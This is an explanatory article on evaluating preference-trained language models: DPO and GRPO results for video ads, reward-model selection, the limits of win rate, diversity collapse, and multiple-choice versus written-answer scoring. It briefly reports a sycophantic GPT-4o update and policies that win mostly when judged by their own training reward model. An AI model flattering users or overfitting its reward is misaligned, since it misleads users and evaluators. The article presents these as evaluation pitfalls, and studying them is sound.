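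The gain over guessing is real, since it exceeds the margin of error of about 1.4 points for each of the two stages, each tested on 5,000 held-out pairs. It may also be better than it seems, because click rates are noisy labels. If all 12 videos had a true click rate of 2% and 1,000 views each, the highest and lowest observed rates would be about 2.7% and 1.3% by chance. Even a separate reward model trained on about a million pairs reached only 60.85% accuracy.

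The accuracy figure is therefore evidence that DPO learned something about which videos get clicks, but it doesn't establish that the DPO policy makes better advertisements. To test that, Bu and colleagues generated new videos and used two reward models to compare them with videos from the fine-tuned model. One reward model was trained on clicks and the other on people's judgements of quality. They also tested policies trained further with GRPO, using one or both reward models.

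| Policy | Win rate, click-based judge | Win rate, quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.18% | 49.48% |
| GRPO with the click reward | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| GRPO with the quality reward | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| GRPO with both rewards | 60.52% | 55.86% |

The DPO policy did somewhat better on predicted clicks but no better on quality. The GRPO results call for more caution because the judges are the same reward models that trained those policies. When GRPO used only one reward, the policy won about 60% of comparisons judged by that reward model but only 51 to 52% of those judged by the other. The lower figures are better evidence of general improvement, and the improvement they show is small.

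The strongest evidence comes from an online test with real users, in which the policy trained with DPO and GRPO had a 2.72% higher click rate and a 2.63% higher conversion rate than the fine-tuned model. These are relative changes, so a click rate of 2% would become about 2.05%. The test covered both training methods together, so the contribution of DPO alone is unknown, and the paper gives no margins of error. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, so the researchers trained a second reward model to detect clickbait and visual faults.

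### Picking a reward model from a leaderboard

The quality reward model in the advertising study ranked 69.5% of human-labelled pairs correctly, but only 53.3% of pairs labelled by clicks. A developer who wanted more clicks and saw only the first score would overestimate how useful the model was. The human-labelled pairs were also easier than average, because Bu and colleagues kept only pairs that all three annotators agreed on.

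A leaderboard that measures the right preference can still mislead if a reward model doesn't suit the policy, as in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues. A developer can use the leaderboard to make a shortlist, then use each shortlisted model to score 16 of the policy's own answers to each of a few hundred prompts. Human raters need to compare answers only for the prompts where the models' top-scoring answers differ.

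A reward model that does well on this test can still do badly under PPO, so the developer should also do a short training run with each finalist and have a different judge compare the resulting policies. Mahadik and colleagues found that short runs greatly reduced the compute needed to choose DPO settings, though they didn't test this for reward models.

### Choosing by win rate alone

Win rate gives little weight to rare but serious failures. If an update makes one answer in 200 dangerous, the win rate falls by at most half a percentage point, which small improvements elsewhere can easily offset. A separate safety test also needs many prompts. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 500 prompts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.6%.

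Raters and users can also overlook more common failures. Raters often miss confident factual errors, and users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Developers therefore need separate limits on factual errors and unsafe answers, and these limits must apply even when a model's win rate is high.

Win rate doesn't measure diversity either, because it usually uses one answer per prompt. A model that writes the same good story every time can win as often as one that writes many different good stories. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many distinct meanings the answers contained.

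On creative writing prompts, the final models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of distinct stories out of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This drop was easy to miss because vocabulary became more varied. In the reasoning version of Olmo, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on these prompts, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

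Which stage was responsible depended on the training data. The table shows how each stage changed the average difference in meaning across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

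DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct version than in the Think version, partly because the Think version already had little diversity left. Turning off the Think version's written reasoning didn't restore its diversity. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average, but won only about half of the creative writing comparisons.

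Some loss of diversity is desirable, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On instruction-following tasks, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on one set of programming tasks.

Preference training can also remove reasonable minority answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the optimal RLHF or DPO policy exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes the first answer 98% of the time. Its win rate over the reference model is about 55%, which looks like a modest improvement even though the second answer has almost disappeared.

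After post-training, a model may be unable to give the minority view even on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. As training continued, the models increasingly failed to follow instructions to answer from the other side. In most of these failures, they also couldn't identify which answer expressed the requested view. Training them to recognise the views restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving their usual answers.

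These experiments show that evaluators need to test both which view a model gives by default and whether it can give another when asked. Because the experiments were deliberately one-sided, they don't show how much ordinary training affects released models.

### Reading multiple-choice scores as evidence about written answers

The models in that study trained only on multiple-choice questions, but their written answers also changed, though at a different rate. Some checkpoints no longer chose the opposing option but could still write arguments for that view.

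Multiple-choice tests have the same basic limitation as preference accuracy because they measure how a model chooses among answers it didn't write. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares several scoring methods on hard mathematics questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B. A program determined whether each written answer was correct. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

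| Scoring method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest likelihood | 0.07 |
| Show all the options and ask for a choice | 0.26 |
| Ask whether each option is correct, one at a time | 0.43 |
| Have DeepSeek-V3 judge the written answer without the solution | 0.72 |
| Have a 1.7-billion-parameter model match the written answer to the solution | 0.97 |

Scoring options by likelihood, the method closest to likelihood ranking accuracy, was almost useless here. Asking about each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% estimated from written answers. But agreement was low because the two methods often marked different questions as correct, so a realistic average can still hide errors on individual questions.

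The options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where guessing gives about 10%. This shows that the options contain clues, but it doesn't prove that models use them when they can see the question.

Newer models also do worse when they have no answer options to choose from. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on medical questions and used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare their written answers with the correct ones. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. The average lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same company grew from 10.1 points to 13.4, so the multiple-choice test understated the difference.

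Part of the 31-point fall probably comes from questions that make no sense without answer options. The researchers used all 2,576 questions from three benchmarks, including a question that asks only for "the true statement" about a type of tooth. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for being too vague or having several correct answers. Scores on the remaining questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, still fell by more than 20%, so vague questions can't explain the whole effect.

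Multiple-choice results can still rank models correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 850 news questions, each asked with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without them, but the models ranked in the same order. But removing the options changed the rankings in the medical study and the study by Chandak and colleagues. Multiple choice is therefore safer for separating models of very different ability than for choosing between models of similar ability.

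Multiple-choice accuracy can overstate or understate how well a model answers in its own words. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of audio understanding, models passed 19% of items only in multiple choice and 6% only when they wrote their own answers. On one item, all five models wrote the right answer, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the choices.

Scores for written answers depend on who or what grades them. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video questions, found that changing the judge model shifted scores for the same answers by up to 14.7 points, while repeated scoring with the same judge barely changed the results. Giving the judge a reference answer helps when there is one correct answer, but many requests, such as those for summaries or stories, have no single correct answer.

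### Matching the metric to the decision

| Purpose | Primary metric | Check on it | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a loss | Implicit reward accuracy on training and held-out pairs | Average implicit reward of the preferred answers, and a few sampled answers | Which accuracy it is, where the pairs came from, the reference model and β |
| Screening reward models | Reward model accuracy on pairs from the prompts planned for training | A short training run with each finalist, with a different judge for the results | Source of the labels, number of pairs, base model of each reward model, and results for the trained policies |
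| Choosing a checkpoint | Win rate of fresh answers against a fixed opponent | Factual errors, safety failures, diversity over several samples, answer length and KL divergence | Results for every checkpoint, the judge, prompts, sampling settings and margins of error |
| Comparing released models | Win rate on the intended task, or correctness of written answers where a reference exists | Human verdicts on a sample of answers from each model, and a judge from another model family | Prompts, opponent, judge, treatment of ties and length, sampling settings and margins of error |
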